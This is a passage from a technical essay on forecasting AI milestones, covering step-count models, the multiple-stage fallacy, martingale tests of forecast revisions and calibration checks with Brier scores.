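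If the forecaster thinks that two steps and eight steps are equally likely, the average is still five, but her probability is 40% instead of 33%. The chance is 64% with two steps and 17% with eight, so removing three steps raises the probability by 31 points, while adding three lowers it by only 16. Without a deadline, uncertainty about the number of steps always raises the probability in this model, as long as the average number stays the same.

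Successes also move the forecast more when the number of steps is uncertain. With five known steps, the first success raises it from 33% to 41%, because she divides by the 80% probability of that success. With either two or eight steps, the first success raises it from 40% to 50%. A second success then either reaches the milestone or shows that six more steps remain, in which case her forecast drops to 26%.

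### Dividing the work into steps

One objection is that nobody can say what counts as a step. A commenter under *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's article, makes a similar complaint about models that treat each year as a trial. He doesn't think a "first trial" at building general AI is defined clearly enough to have a sensible probability, and he calls the approach "useless".

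How finely a forecaster divides the remaining work into steps can change her probabilities a lot. Suppose she has ten steps left, at an average of one a year, and splits each in half, giving 20 steps at two a year. The expected wait is still ten years, but her probability of reaching the milestone within five years falls from 3% to 0.3%, and her probability of reaching it within fifteen years rises from 93% to 98%. By treating the halves as independent, she assumes that good and bad luck will average out more, and she has no evidence for this.

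She could avoid the problem by assuming that when one half of a step is slow, the other half tends to be slow too. The problem is also much less serious when she is very unsure how much work remains. In the example with five or fifteen steps, splitting each step in half gives ten or thirty steps at two a year. Her five-year probability then falls only from 28% to 27%, and her fifteen-year probability from 77% to 76%, because most of her uncertainty is about the total amount of work, which splitting the steps doesn't change.

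Steps may also depend on a common cause, such as funding or the supply of computer chips. Suppose there are exactly ten steps, but the pace throughout is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 steps a year. The five-year probability is then 11%, rather than the 3% given by a known pace of one step a year, and the fifteen-year probability is 61% rather than 93%. Treating correlated steps as independent makes a forecaster too sure of the date, much as pretending to know the number of steps does.

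Treating steps as sequential when researchers can work on them in parallel is a more serious error. If five steps take a year each on average, the chance of finishing them all within five years is 56% if researchers must do them in order, but 97% if five teams can start at once. Alternative routes also raise the probability. With two independent routes to the milestone, each ten steps long, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is 79%, compared with 54% for a single route.

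These objections are good reasons to vary the number and arrangement of the steps and check which results still hold. The early probabilities are especially sensitive to these choices, so a forecaster who gives 0.3% because she happened to list 20 steps instead of ten shouldn't trust that number much.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

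*Multiple stage fallacy*, an Alignment Forum entry, describes a kind of argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave that name. In its main example, a person lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. The alleged problem is that this method can make almost anything look improbable, including things that actually happen.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people estimate the later stages without properly imagining that the earlier ones succeeded. A candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. For example, suppose five steps are either all easy, with a 95% chance of success each, or all hard, with a 65% chance each, and a forecaster considers the two cases equally likely. The average chance per step is 80%. Raising that to the fifth power gives a 33% chance of completing all five steps, but the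 correct figure is 44%. After four successes, the chance of the fifth is 90%, because the steps are probably easy.

According to the entry, Silver's 2% may still have been reasonable. If 2% was right at the start and 75% was right after four stages, then the chance of passing those four was 2/75, or just under 3%. That implies an average of about 40% for each of the first four stages, while the 75% implies about 87% for each of the last two. Silver's error was probably in his numbers for the later stages, and it would have mattered most if he had used them to update his forecast.

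Yudkowsky also says that people overlook alternative routes and prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale. This preference has a larger effect when there are more stages. If an event with a 70% chance is split into ten stages, each stage needs an average probability of 96.5%. Someone who is uncomfortable going above 90% for any stage will end up at about 35%.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends the method. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no alternative route likely enough to matter. He concedes that it is really hard to imagine several surprising successes and update as much as one would after actually seeing them. But he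 points out that businesses routinely estimate sales in stages, from the first website visit to the final purchase, and do better than if they guessed the total directly. This is a fair point, but a business can measure each stage on thousands of customers, and nobody can do this for a milestone that happens once.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give the most detailed application to AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and require that it be deployed at scale by 2043. They list ten conditions, with probabilities from 16% (running the AI for under $25 an hour per human equivalent) to 95% (avoiding a severe depression). The product is 0.4%. For it to reach 10%, the geometric mean of the ten probabilities would have to be about 79% instead of about 58%.

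They admit that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds", but answer that their steps are generic enough to cover most routes and that their probabilities are conditional. For example, they expect chip factories to be built much faster in a world on the way to AGI than otherwise, but they also expect more danger of war and regulation in that world.

Some of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conditions still seem to overlap. They give a 46% chance that the world massively expands chip and power production by 2043, then a 70% chance that war doesn't derail progress. But a war over Taiwan that shut down most of the world's AI chip production would probably have prevented that expansion, so if the expansion succeeded, the chance that no such war occurred should be higher than it was at the start. They acknowledge in a footnote that a different order might make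 more sense in places. Yet even without war, regulation and the other three sources of derailment, the remaining five steps give a probability of only 1.1%.

Forecasters who publish a table like theirs also commit themselves to future revisions. If researchers invent the algorithms, find a way for AI to learn faster than people, and get the cost below $25 an hour, the forecast should rise from 0.4% to 10%. If they also build cheap, capable robots and enough chips and power, it should reach 38%. These numbers assume there is no news except that the steps succeeded, but readers can use them to check the forecast long before 2043.

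In a more recent dispute, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog split the risk that AI will destroy or disempower humanity into five stages and estimated it at 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accuses him of the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger knew about the fallacy and said he had conditioned each stage's probability on the earlier stages. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of the many claims an argument depends on.

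Harms gives a good example of how arbitrary the stages can be. Suppose someone divides humanity's survival over the next hundred years into a hundred stages, one for each year, and finds 99% a reasonable guess for each. The chance of surviving them all is 37%, so she arrives at a 63% chance of doom without learning anything about AI. His objection about alternative routes is also strong here, because the five stages leave out people who deliberately misuse an obedient AI. The blogger himself gives that an 8% chance, three times the probability he calculated from the stages he listed.

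Listing alternative ways for an event to happen can make it seem too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post, describes this reverse form of the fallacy. If someone lists twelve independent ways and gives each a 10% chance out of modesty, the chance that at least one happens is 72%.

The product is still exactly right if the conditional probabilities are right and every stage is necessary. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95% to three premises about AI catastrophe, then calls the product of 77% a bit too low, probably because he hadn't properly allowed for the fallacy. If he is right, at least one of the three probabilities is also too low or he has left out another route to catastrophe, and he should correct that directly.

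A better check is for the forecaster to imagine a world in which all but the last two stages have succeeded and make a fresh forecast of the outcome. If she says 75% but her probabilities for the last two stages imply 25%, she has found Silver's mistake without having to wait for events.

### Counting what AI still lacks

Few published models of AI timelines treat the number of missing steps as uncertain. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, comes closest. It treats each year since 1956 as an attempt to build AGI with an unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule would have given the first year a 50% chance, which Davidson considers far too high. In one of his preferred versions, the chance starts at 1 in 300, and 64 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 364.

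In an extension, he supposes that AGI requires several independent achievements. In an appendix, he assumes that some number of them are still missing, that researchers have worked on each since 1956, and that each started with the 50% chance given by Laplace's rule. As of 2020, each missing achievement then has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, and AGI requires all of them.

| Achievements still missing | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
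|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

In this model, solving one of three missing problems should multiply the forecast for 2036 by five. But a forecaster who doesn't know how many problems are missing has to average across the columns rather than use the middle one. If she considers one to five equally likely, her forecast for 2036 is about 5%, which is six times the figure for three missing problems. Davidson suggests that adding uncertainty about the number of achievements is perhaps the most interesting way to extend his work.

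His main results use only the fact that researchers haven't completed every achievement AGI needs, without assuming how many are missing. He adjusts the starting chances so that AGI is equally likely to arrive in the first hundred years however many achievements it needs. The forecast for 2036 is then 4.2% if AGI needs one achievement, 5.4% if it needs two and 6.9% if it needs a hundred. The total hardly matters to someone who doesn't know how many achievements researchers have finished, because even a project with a hundred parts may have only one left. It would matter far more if they knew how many were finished.

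Davidson warns that his independence assumption is very aggressive. If researchers had completed 997 of 1,000 achievements, the model would still treat the last three as though nobody had learned anything from the others. But a field that had solved 997 such problems would probably have become quite good at solving them.

Another approach is to estimate what fraction of the work is complete. Epoch AI notes that Median Group, a research organization, has attempted this. The group assumes in its model that progress in AI depends on accumulating insights, which it defines as fundamental advances that improve what machines can do without using more resources, such as larger computers.

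Such estimates depend heavily on the fraction of the necessary insights that researchers already have. Suppose they have had 20 and average one more each year. If they are four-fifths of the way, five remain, and the chance that the last arrives within ten years is 97%. If they are halfway, 20 remain, and the chance is 0.3%. A forecaster who considers every fraction equally likely should put the chance at about 32%. If the next insight arrives on time and isn't the last, her forecast for the following ten years falls only to 31%, although learning the true fraction could move it almost anywhere between 0% and 100%.

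Other models measure the distance in computing power or tasks. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain and arrived at a median date of 2050. Later models, including one by Davidson, added AI's effect on the speed of AI research. AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost all mental work.

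If AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI, the remaining steps won't all take equally long. Suppose five steps remain, the first takes a year on average, and each completed step makes the next one 50% faster. The expected wait is then 2.6 years instead of five. Even if researchers complete the first step exactly on schedule, more than a third of the expected wait is over, compared with a fifth if every step took a year.

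## Tests that use only the path of a forecast

An evaluator can check a forecaster against her conditional forecasts, or against her count of the remaining steps, only if she wrote them down. Most forecasters publish just a series of probabilities. Several tests use that series alone, and they don't require the evaluator to judge how much any piece of news should have moved the forecast. They all rest on the martingale property, so they work only when every forecast in the series concerns the same event.

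### Revisions that predict one another

In 1987, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a simple test for forecasts of quantities rather than probabilities. As Wilkinson and Ferro describe it, he called forecasts weakly efficient if each one is unbiased and uses all the information in the earlier ones. Revisions to such forecasts should average zero and be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. If one rise tended to follow another, the forecaster could have raised the forecast further the first time.

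An evaluator can plot each revision against the previous one for the same question. An upward slope suggests that the forecaster moves too slowly, spreading one update over several revisions. A downward slope suggests that she overshoots and then corrects herself, or that her numbers are noisy.

The plot has to include every question, even those that ended abruptly. In the earlier example of the ten-sided die, a fall almost always follows a fall, but the correlation is still zero because a rare jump to 100% balances the many small falls. An evaluator who left out the series in which a zero came up would see only falls and blame the forecaster for them.

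Tests in standard statistical software can also reject coherent forecasts too often. Augenblick and Rabin simulated sets of 100 forecast paths by a perfect Bayesian, and an ordinary correlation test wrongly rejected 67% of the sets instead of the intended 5%. Two common tests that use several earlier revisions rejected every set. These tests assume that revisions are about equally variable throughout, but probabilities near 0% or 100% usually move much less than those near 50%. Regressions that allow for unequal variability mostly avoid the problem.

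In *Efficient probability sequences*, Regnier (2014) adapts Nordhaus's idea to probabilities given at several lead times (lengths of time before the outcome). She calls a forecasting system efficient if nobody can improve its latest forecast, on average, with a formula that uses only the forecasts in the series. This requires that events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time at every lead time, and that earlier forecasts add no information to the latest one. Events given a 90% probability should happen equally often whether the forecast was early or late, though early forecasts that extreme should be rarer.

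An evaluator needs outcomes to check those two properties, but can check a third from the forecasts alone. For all the questions that stand at 30% today, next year's forecasts should average 30%, whatever the forecasts were last year. Suppose half of these questions rose from 20% and half fell from 40%. If next year the first half averages 34% and the second 26%, the forecaster has been moving the forecasts too little each time.

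Regnier illustrates the difference between fixed events and rolling windows with a hurricane. In 2012, as Hurricane Sandy approached, the US National Hurricane Center gave daily probabilities that winds above 34 knots would reach New York City in the 24 hours from the morning of October 29. These rose from 14% to 31%, 42%, 80% and 92%, and the winds did reach the city in that period. The daily forecasts for a window that stayed about two days ahead were 6%, then 42%, then less than 1%. The last two numbers are for different days, so the drop between them isn't a revision.

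*Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* (Regnier, 2018) develops methods for evaluating a sample of forecasts and applies them to the Center's. A hurricane center soon accumulates hundreds of series of forecasts, but someone who forecasts AI milestones may have ten, most of them unfinished.

### Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin base their test on the identity between expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty. For every revision from p to q, the evaluator calculates the excess movement x, which is the squared revision minus the fall in uncertainty. With n revisions, she divides the average of x by its standard deviation and multiplies by √n. If the result is beyond about ±1.96, she rejects coherent updating at the usual 5% level. She also reports total movement divided by the total fall in uncertainty, which should be close to 1.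 A ratio of 1.2 means that the forecaster moved 20% more than her gain in certainty accounts for, for instance a movement of 6 while her uncertainty fell by 5. (The figures here are from the 2019 working paper. The journal version appeared in 2021.)

Since x equals (2p − 1)(p − q), the test detects only whether forecasts tend to drift back towards 50% (a positive result) or away from it (a negative result). From exactly 50%, x is zero wherever the forecast moves next, so someone who moved from 50% to 75% on every question would pass, despite being plainly incoherent.

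The drift towards or away from 50% is still worth testing because common biases produce it. Augenblick and Rabin describe four of them with one equation,

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

A Bayesian gives both her earlier evidence (α) and the new signal (β) a weight of 1. Base-rate neglect means giving the earlier evidence too little weight (α below 1), and confirmation bias means giving it too much (α above 1). Overreaction means giving the new signal too much weight (β above 1), and underreaction means giving it too little (β below 1).

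One of their examples is a forecaster who correctly starts at 20% and receives a signal that is right four times in five. The table shows the forecasts she would reach under each bias and what an evaluator should expect to find on average.

| Forecaster | After a good signal | After a bad signal | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 6% | 0.042 | 0.042 | 1.0 |
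| Base-rate neglect (α = ½) | 67% | 11% | 0.075 | 0.022 | 3.5 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 80% | 2% | 0.138 | 0.098 | 1.4 |
| Underreaction (β = ½) | 33% | 11% | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.5 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 20% | 2% | 0.023 | 0.098 | 0.2 |

Someone who overreacts to signals shows more movement and more uncertainty reduction than a Bayesian would, and someone who underreacts shows less of both. Base-rate neglect produces more movement and less certainty, while confirmation bias produces less movement and more certainty. But an evaluator can make these comparisons only if she knows how a Bayesian would have responded to the same signals. With only the path, she has to rely on the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction, and several biases can produce the same ratio.

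Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who see 20 signals and then the answer. A forecaster who gave each signal 115% of its proper weight had a ratio of 1.16, and one who gave her prior 95% of its proper weight had a ratio of 1.14. So a ratio of about 1.15 could come from moderate overreaction or very slight forgetting. A forecaster who underreacted, giving each signal 85% of its proper weight, had a ratio of 0.84. Confirmation bias had a weaker effect, and none of the strengths they tried brought the ratio below 0.87.

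Adding the outcome to the path can reverse the result. In the table, the forecaster with confirmation bias has a ratio of 0.2 before the answer is known. If the event happens when her forecast is at 2%, she has to jump to 100%, and including such jumps raises her expected ratio to 1.07. The underreactor's ratio also rises, but only to 0.87.

### A single path

An evaluator may have only one path and want to know whether it moved too much. A coherent forecaster who starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25. Movement is never negative, so it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. If it did so more often, those cases alone would push the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower the cutoff from 5 to 2.69 by also bounding the variance of movement, and to about 2.07 with a different proof. They believe, based on numerical work, that the true cutoff is close to 1.31.

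For a forecast that starts at 30%, the first two methods give cutoffs of 4.2 and 2.48. A forecaster who always revises by twenty points would need 62 revisions to reach 2.48, which would take 62 years at one revision a year.

Another test looks at how high a forecast climbed before the event failed to happen. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, show that if a coherent forecast starts at p and moves without jumps, the chance that it peaked at x or higher, given that the event failed, is

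[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − x)/x].

For failed events that started at 30%, the formula gives a 29% chance that the forecast peaked at 60% or higher, 11% for 80% and just under 5% for 90%. At the 5% level, an evaluator could therefore reject a forecast that rose from 30% to 90% before the event failed, but not one that peaked at 80%. If the forecast moves in jumps, these percentages are upper bounds, so using the formula won't produce too many false alarms.

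Pipping-Gamón and Wyner tried this on the win probabilities that the sports network ESPN publishes during games. In an evenly matched game, the eventual loser's win probability should reach 90% at some point one time in nine. The 1,832 American football games fitted the formula reasonably well. In the 8,261 basketball games, 13.1% of the losers' peaks fell in the range that should have held only the most extreme 10%. The basketball model might overreact, but they note that rounding, smoothing or delays in the published numbers could also be responsible.

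No test can reject a single path for moving too little. Augenblick and Rabin prove this with the example of a politician who must avoid a gaffe. If he faces a great many days with a tiny chance of a gaffe on each, and an observer starts out 50% confident that he will avoid one throughout, the forecast has an even chance of rising to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing.

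A forecaster at 30% with twenty years to go is in a similar position if her only evidence is whether the milestone has arrived. Her forecast has a 70% chance of sliding to zero without a jump. If the hazard is constant and she publishes monthly, the movement along that path is about 0.0004, or one five-hundredth of the 0.21 she expected. Movement this low can't be evidence of incoherence, because it had a 70% chance of happening.

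A forecast that stays at 30% and hasn't resolved looks even better on these tests, because its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero and it never rises above its starting value.

### How many questions it takes

With enough questions, an evaluator can detect too little movement. The safest method assumes the worst case for how evidence arrives. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that for 200 independent questions starting at 50%, total movement should average 50 and has a 95% chance of falling between 14.6 and 85.4. For 20 questions, the method gives an upper limit of 16.2 but no lower limit. By the same formula, an evaluator needs at least 123 questions to get a lower limit for a forecaster who starts at 30%.

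Augenblick and Rabin's main test needs fewer questions because it relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent quantities is approximately normally distributed. Having many revisions isn't enough to justify this approximation. A coherent observer of the politician's success would have thousands of tiny revisions, all with negative excess movement, and the test would wrongly reject her with great confidence. After simulating over 300,000 mixtures of possible revisions, they suggest using the test only when total movement is at least 3. At that level, the false-alarm rate stayed below 10% in 97% of the mixtures.

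For resolved questions, they suggest that an evaluator can instead add up p(1 − p) across the questions, where p is the forecast at the start of each question, and require the sum to reach 3.

| Starting forecast | Resolved questions for the main test | Questions before the worst-case method has a lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 101 |
| 30% | 15 | 123 |
| 10% | 34 | 314 |
| 1% | 304 | 3,011 |

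The false-alarm rate can be trusted only with at least fifteen resolved questions at 30%, and detecting a modest bias takes far more. In the simulations, one forecaster gave each signal 85% of its proper weight. With up to 100 signals per path, Augenblick and Rabin's test detected her bias 13% of the time with ten paths, 25% with thirty and 63% with a hundred. A correlation test detected it only 14% of the time with a hundred paths, though Augenblick and Rabin expect that test to do better against someone who overreacts and corrects herself in the next period.

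An evaluator can also use revisions from questions that haven't resolved. If a forecaster gives each question a 30% probability, each has twenty years left, and information arrives evenly, she expects movement of 0.0105 per question per year. Reaching a total expected movement of 3 would then take about 286 question-years, or 58 questions followed for five years. The questions would also have to be fairly independent, and AI milestones aren't, because one surprising model can move a forecaster's probabilities for all of them in the same week.

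Even with enough resolved questions, the test does little to detect a forecaster who never updates. If she stays at 30% until the answer arrives, each question contributes an excess of 0.28 if the answer is yes and −0.12 if it is no. These average zero if 30% of the answers are yes. The test then checks only her calibration, not whether she should have moved sooner.

### When the published numbers are dates

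Forecasters often publish an expected date instead of a probability. Applying the same tests to its movements can be misleading, because a coherent forecaster's expected date can move later several years in a row. Suppose a forecaster's mean date for a milestone is 2050, and it moves one year later every year for five years. That is coherent if each year she saw a 95% chance of a one-year slip and a 5% chance of a breakthrough that would make the date 19 years earlier, because the expected change is then zero. The chance of five slips in a row was 77%.

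Augenblick and Rabin prove in the same way that any series of expected values can be highly probable. For each step in the series, they add a very unlikely move in the opposite direction, large enough to balance it.

To judge the size of the revisions, an evaluator needs the forecaster's variance. The expected sum of squared revisions to a mean equals the expected fall in variance, so a forecaster whose standard deviation is 15 years should expect squared revisions totaling 225 by the time the milestone arrives, equivalent to nine revisions of five years. If she publishes only her mean, the evaluator has nothing to compare the revisions with. Publishing only her median is worse, because a coherent forecaster can expect her median to move in a particular direction. Slipping medians therefore can't show on their own that she is incoherent, nor can steady ones show that she is coherent.

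In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine base their tests on the probability each edition gives that the milestone will arrive by one fixed date. The evaluator takes this date, or threshold, from the first edition's distribution. If she uses the median date, for example, the series starts at 50%. She has to choose the date before looking at the later editions, or she may pick the one whose probability moved most suspiciously.

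They recommend three checks. A plot of later probabilities against earlier ones should cluster around the diagonal. In a regression of revisions on earlier probabilities, the coefficients should be zero. The squared revisions should add up, on average, to the starting uncertainty. If the evaluator uses the 50% date for every milestone, every series starts with an uncertainty of 0.25, so she can average them even if one date is 2031 and another is 2060.

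For an unresolved question, she can add the movement so far to the uncertainty that remains. Foster and Stine show that this sum is also a martingale. Suppose the probability of arrival by 2040 goes from 50% to 46%, 48% and 41% over four editions. The movement is 0.007 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.242. Their total is 0.249, almost the same as the starting total of 0.25. If the forecast had stayed at 50%, the total would have been exactly 0.25.

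Movement varied widely between individual simulated series, even though every forecast was correct. Across 250 series with a starting uncertainty of 0.1875, movement averaged 0.179, a difference well within the sampling error of 0.02. In single series, it ranged from nearly zero to far more than the average.

Foster and Stine apply their method to professional basketball. A crude model that used only the score gave a five-point lead the same weight in the first quarter as in the last ten seconds, so its forecasts moved far too much. Forecasts from a model that also used the time left moved less, but still too much. They then adjusted the second model's forecasts using only the forecasts themselves. This brought average movement to about 0.25, the right amount for games that start at 50%, and slightly reduced the errors. Foster and Stine write that they have seen too much movement more often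 than too little.

### Later forecasts as stand-ins for the outcome

A threshold test uses only one point of each distribution. Wilkinson and Ferro test the whole distribution with the probability integral transform (PIT), the share of a forecaster's distribution at or before the actual outcome. If she gave a 90% chance that the milestone would arrive by the end of 2045, and it arrives then, the PIT value is 0.9. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions.

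A distant milestone has no outcome yet, so Wilkinson and Ferro use a four-step procedure to draw a synthetic outcome from the next edition of the forecast.

1. Take two successive editions of the forecast and draw a date at random from the *later* one.
2. Find the share of the *earlier* edition that lies at or before that date. This is the synthetic PIT value.
3. Repeat for every pair of neighboring editions. For the last edition, use the real outcome if it is known.
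4. Check whether the values look like independent draws from an even spread between 0 and 1, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and the expected shares.

This works because a coherent forecaster's next distribution equals her present one on average. A date drawn from next year's edition is therefore, as far as she can tell now, a random date from this year's. (If an edition puts a lump of probability on a single date, the procedure picks a random value within the lump.)

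In one of their examples, a forecaster predicts the sum of several random shocks, which she learns one at a time. After each shock, she knows where the center of her forecast should be, but she is reluctant to change it much and moves it only halfway there. If a shock should move the center by eight units, she moves it by four, then two, then one. The correlation between her successive revisions soon approaches one half, so Nordhaus's test can detect the fault. The synthetic PIT values also show it. If there are five shocks and the first is two standard deviations above average, 61% of the draws from her next forecast will be above her current median, instead of 50%.

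Their second forecaster centers her forecasts correctly but believes that the shocks have twice their real standard deviation, so her distributions are too wide. Her mean forecasts pass Nordhaus's test because their revisions average zero and are uncorrelated. But her synthetic PIT values bunch up in the middle, because her next forecast is closer to her present center than her present forecast implies. With five shocks, 54% of the first synthetic values fall between 0.25 and 0.75, instead of the expected 50%. The share rises to 61% for the fourth synthetic value and 82% for the real outcome.

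So the fault is hardest to see early, when a long-range evaluator most needs to see it. Six annual editions also give only five synthetic PIT values, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would reject at the 5% level only if the largest gap exceeded about 0.56, for instance if all five values were above 0.56. If a forecaster publishes only a few percentiles, the evaluator also has to fill in the rest of the distribution herself.

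Wilkinson and Ferro also construct a series of three incoherent forecasts that passes the test when an evaluator compares neighboring editions but fails when she compares the first with the third. It is therefore worth repeating the test with some editions left out.

### Why a forecaster who ignores the news can pass

Suppose a forecaster publishes the same distribution every year. A date drawn from next year's distribution is then also a random draw from this year's, so her synthetic PIT values are uniformly distributed. Wilkinson and Ferro's criterion allows her to use only part of the evidence, and she can meet it while ignoring all the news. Only the last PIT value, which uses the real outcome, could count against her, and one value among many rarely changes the result.

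They suggest a stricter version for evaluators who know what information the forecaster had. Each synthetic PIT value should be independent of that information as well as of her earlier forecasts. For example, if she revises upward in most years that follow a good benchmark result, she probably gave the result too little weight when it came out. The evaluator still doesn't need to judge how much the result should have moved the forecast, only to know that the forecaster could have seen it. But a forecaster who never uses the result would also pass this version until the outcomes arrive.

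The path can reveal one kind of neglect. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent milestones a 30% chance of arriving within twenty years, and the hazard is constant. She raises a forecast to 100% when a milestone arrives and otherwise leaves it alone. After ten years, about 16 have arrived. Her movement is 16 × 0.49, or 7.84, but her uncertainty has fallen by only 16 × 0.21, or 3.36. The ratio is 2.3, so her forecasts would easily fail Augenblick and Rabin's test.

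She fails for moving too much, even though she left 84 of the 100 forecasts unchanged. Ten years without an arrival should have lowered those 84 to about 16%, which would have reduced her uncertainty enough to balance the jumps. If the evaluator waits until all 100 questions have resolved, the other forecasts will have dropped to zero or jumped to 100%, and the ratio returns to 1. The evaluator can therefore detect the fault only partway through, and only with many questions.

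### False alarms

The tests assume that the published number is what the forecaster believes. If she reports her belief with a random error, each revision contains the errors from two reports, and the expected excess movement per revision is 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the error. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulation, such errors raised the ratio only slightly. It rose to 1.02 when 95% of the reports made at a true belief of 50% fell within a range ten points wide, and to 1.08 when the range was twenty points wide.

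That simulation had strong signals in every period, though. On a question twenty years from its deadline, real movement is so slow that noise can exceed it. Suppose a forecaster at 30% expects a movement of 0.0105 a year and her reports have a standard error of three percentage points. Noise raises her ratio to about 1.17 if she publishes once a year and to about 3 if she publishes every month. Noise can also hide underreaction by raising a low ratio to 1. An evaluator of long-range forecasts should therefore compare editions that are far apart. This is valid because the identity holds over any interval.

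Augenblick and Rabin doubt that large errors should always be removed, because a forecaster whose beliefs really do wander at random isn't updating as a Bayesian. The case for removing noise is clearer for market prices. In their data from the betting exchange Betfair, dropping very small trades lowered the ratio from 1.046 to 1.012.

Rounding has a smaller and less predictable effect. In the same simulation, rounding to the nearest 5% left the ratio at 1.001, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.094. With signals of other strengths, rounding to 5% gave ratios between 0.986 and 1.05. On a slow question, rounding to 5% turns a belief that wavers between 32.4% and 32.6% into a forecast that jumps between 30% and 35%. A published forecast that stays at 30% may also hide a belief that moved from 28% to 32%.

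Smoothing affects correlations more. If a website publishes the average of this month's forecast and last month's, its successive revisions will have a correlation of one half, even if the underlying forecasts are coherent. The halfway forecaster's correlation settles at the same value.

A crowd forecast can drift because its members change. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives a toy example. At the start of a war, people give an 80% chance of occupation, but events soon show that 10% is more reasonable. The early forecasters don't return to the question, while a few new people arrive each day and say 10%. If there were 100 early forecasters and ten people join each day, the average falls to 74% after one day, 57% after five and 45% after ten. An evaluator would see ten falls in a row and conclude that the crowd underreacts, even though every newcomer says 10%. According to the post, Metaculus's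 actual formula is slightly better than this but doesn't avoid the problem entirely.

Surveys that question different people each year have a similar problem, and their average can also move when nobody has changed their mind. If half the respondents say 20% and half say 40%, the average is 30%. If the next survey happens to reach a group in which a quarter say 20% and three quarters say 40%, the average is 35%. To find out how people update, an evaluator has to follow the same people from one survey to the next.

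## Testing calibration when few long-range questions have resolved

A forecaster who ignores the news can pass the path tests for years, so an evaluator must eventually compare her probabilities with what happened. This is easy in principle, since the evaluator only has to collect all the events to which the forecaster gave 30%, count how many happened, and do the same for every other probability she used.

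### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

A reliability diagram plots the results, with the stated probability along the bottom and the share of events that happened up the side. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. If events she gave 90% happen 75% of the time, and events she gave 10% happen 25% of the time, her points form a line flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. If the points all lie above the diagonal, her probabilities are too low.

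An evaluator who wants a single number can use the average squared error, also known as the Brier score, on which lower is better. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. To see where the errors came from, Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score into two parts. Suppose a forecaster made N forecasts, n of them at the probability f, and a share o of those n events happened. Then

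Brier score = (1/N) Σ n(f − o)² + (1/N) Σ n × o(1 − o),

where each sum runs over all the probabilities she used. (Their manuscript divides by 11, the number of points on their probability scale, but the formula is correct only with N.) The first part measures miscalibration. The second, called refinement, is large when events in the same group turn out differently.

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | (f − o)² | o(1 − o) |
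|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

This forecaster's Brier score is 0.235, and her miscalibration accounts for only 0.01 of it. The other 0.225 is refinement, which equals the uncertainty of the whole set of questions minus resolution, a measure of how informative the forecasts are. Here 110 of the 200 events happened, so the uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475, and her resolution is 0.0225. Someone who said 55% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.2475, which is worse than her score.

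Luck also adds to the first part. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten questions a 30% chance each, chance alone adds about 0.021 to her apparent miscalibration on average, about twice what a real ten-point error adds.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a forecaster says 30%, but such events really happen 40% of the time. If 30% were right, the observed share of n independent events would have a standard error of √(0.21/n). At the 5% level, the evaluator rejects 30% when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors away from it. For this to happen 80% of the time when the true rate is 40%, the ten-point gap has to cover both the 1.96 standard errors and another 0.84 of them, this time calculated at the true rate:

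0.1 = 1.96 × √(0.21/n) + 0.84 × √(0.24/n).

Solving for n gives about 172 questions.

| True rate when she says 30% | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 35% | 676 |
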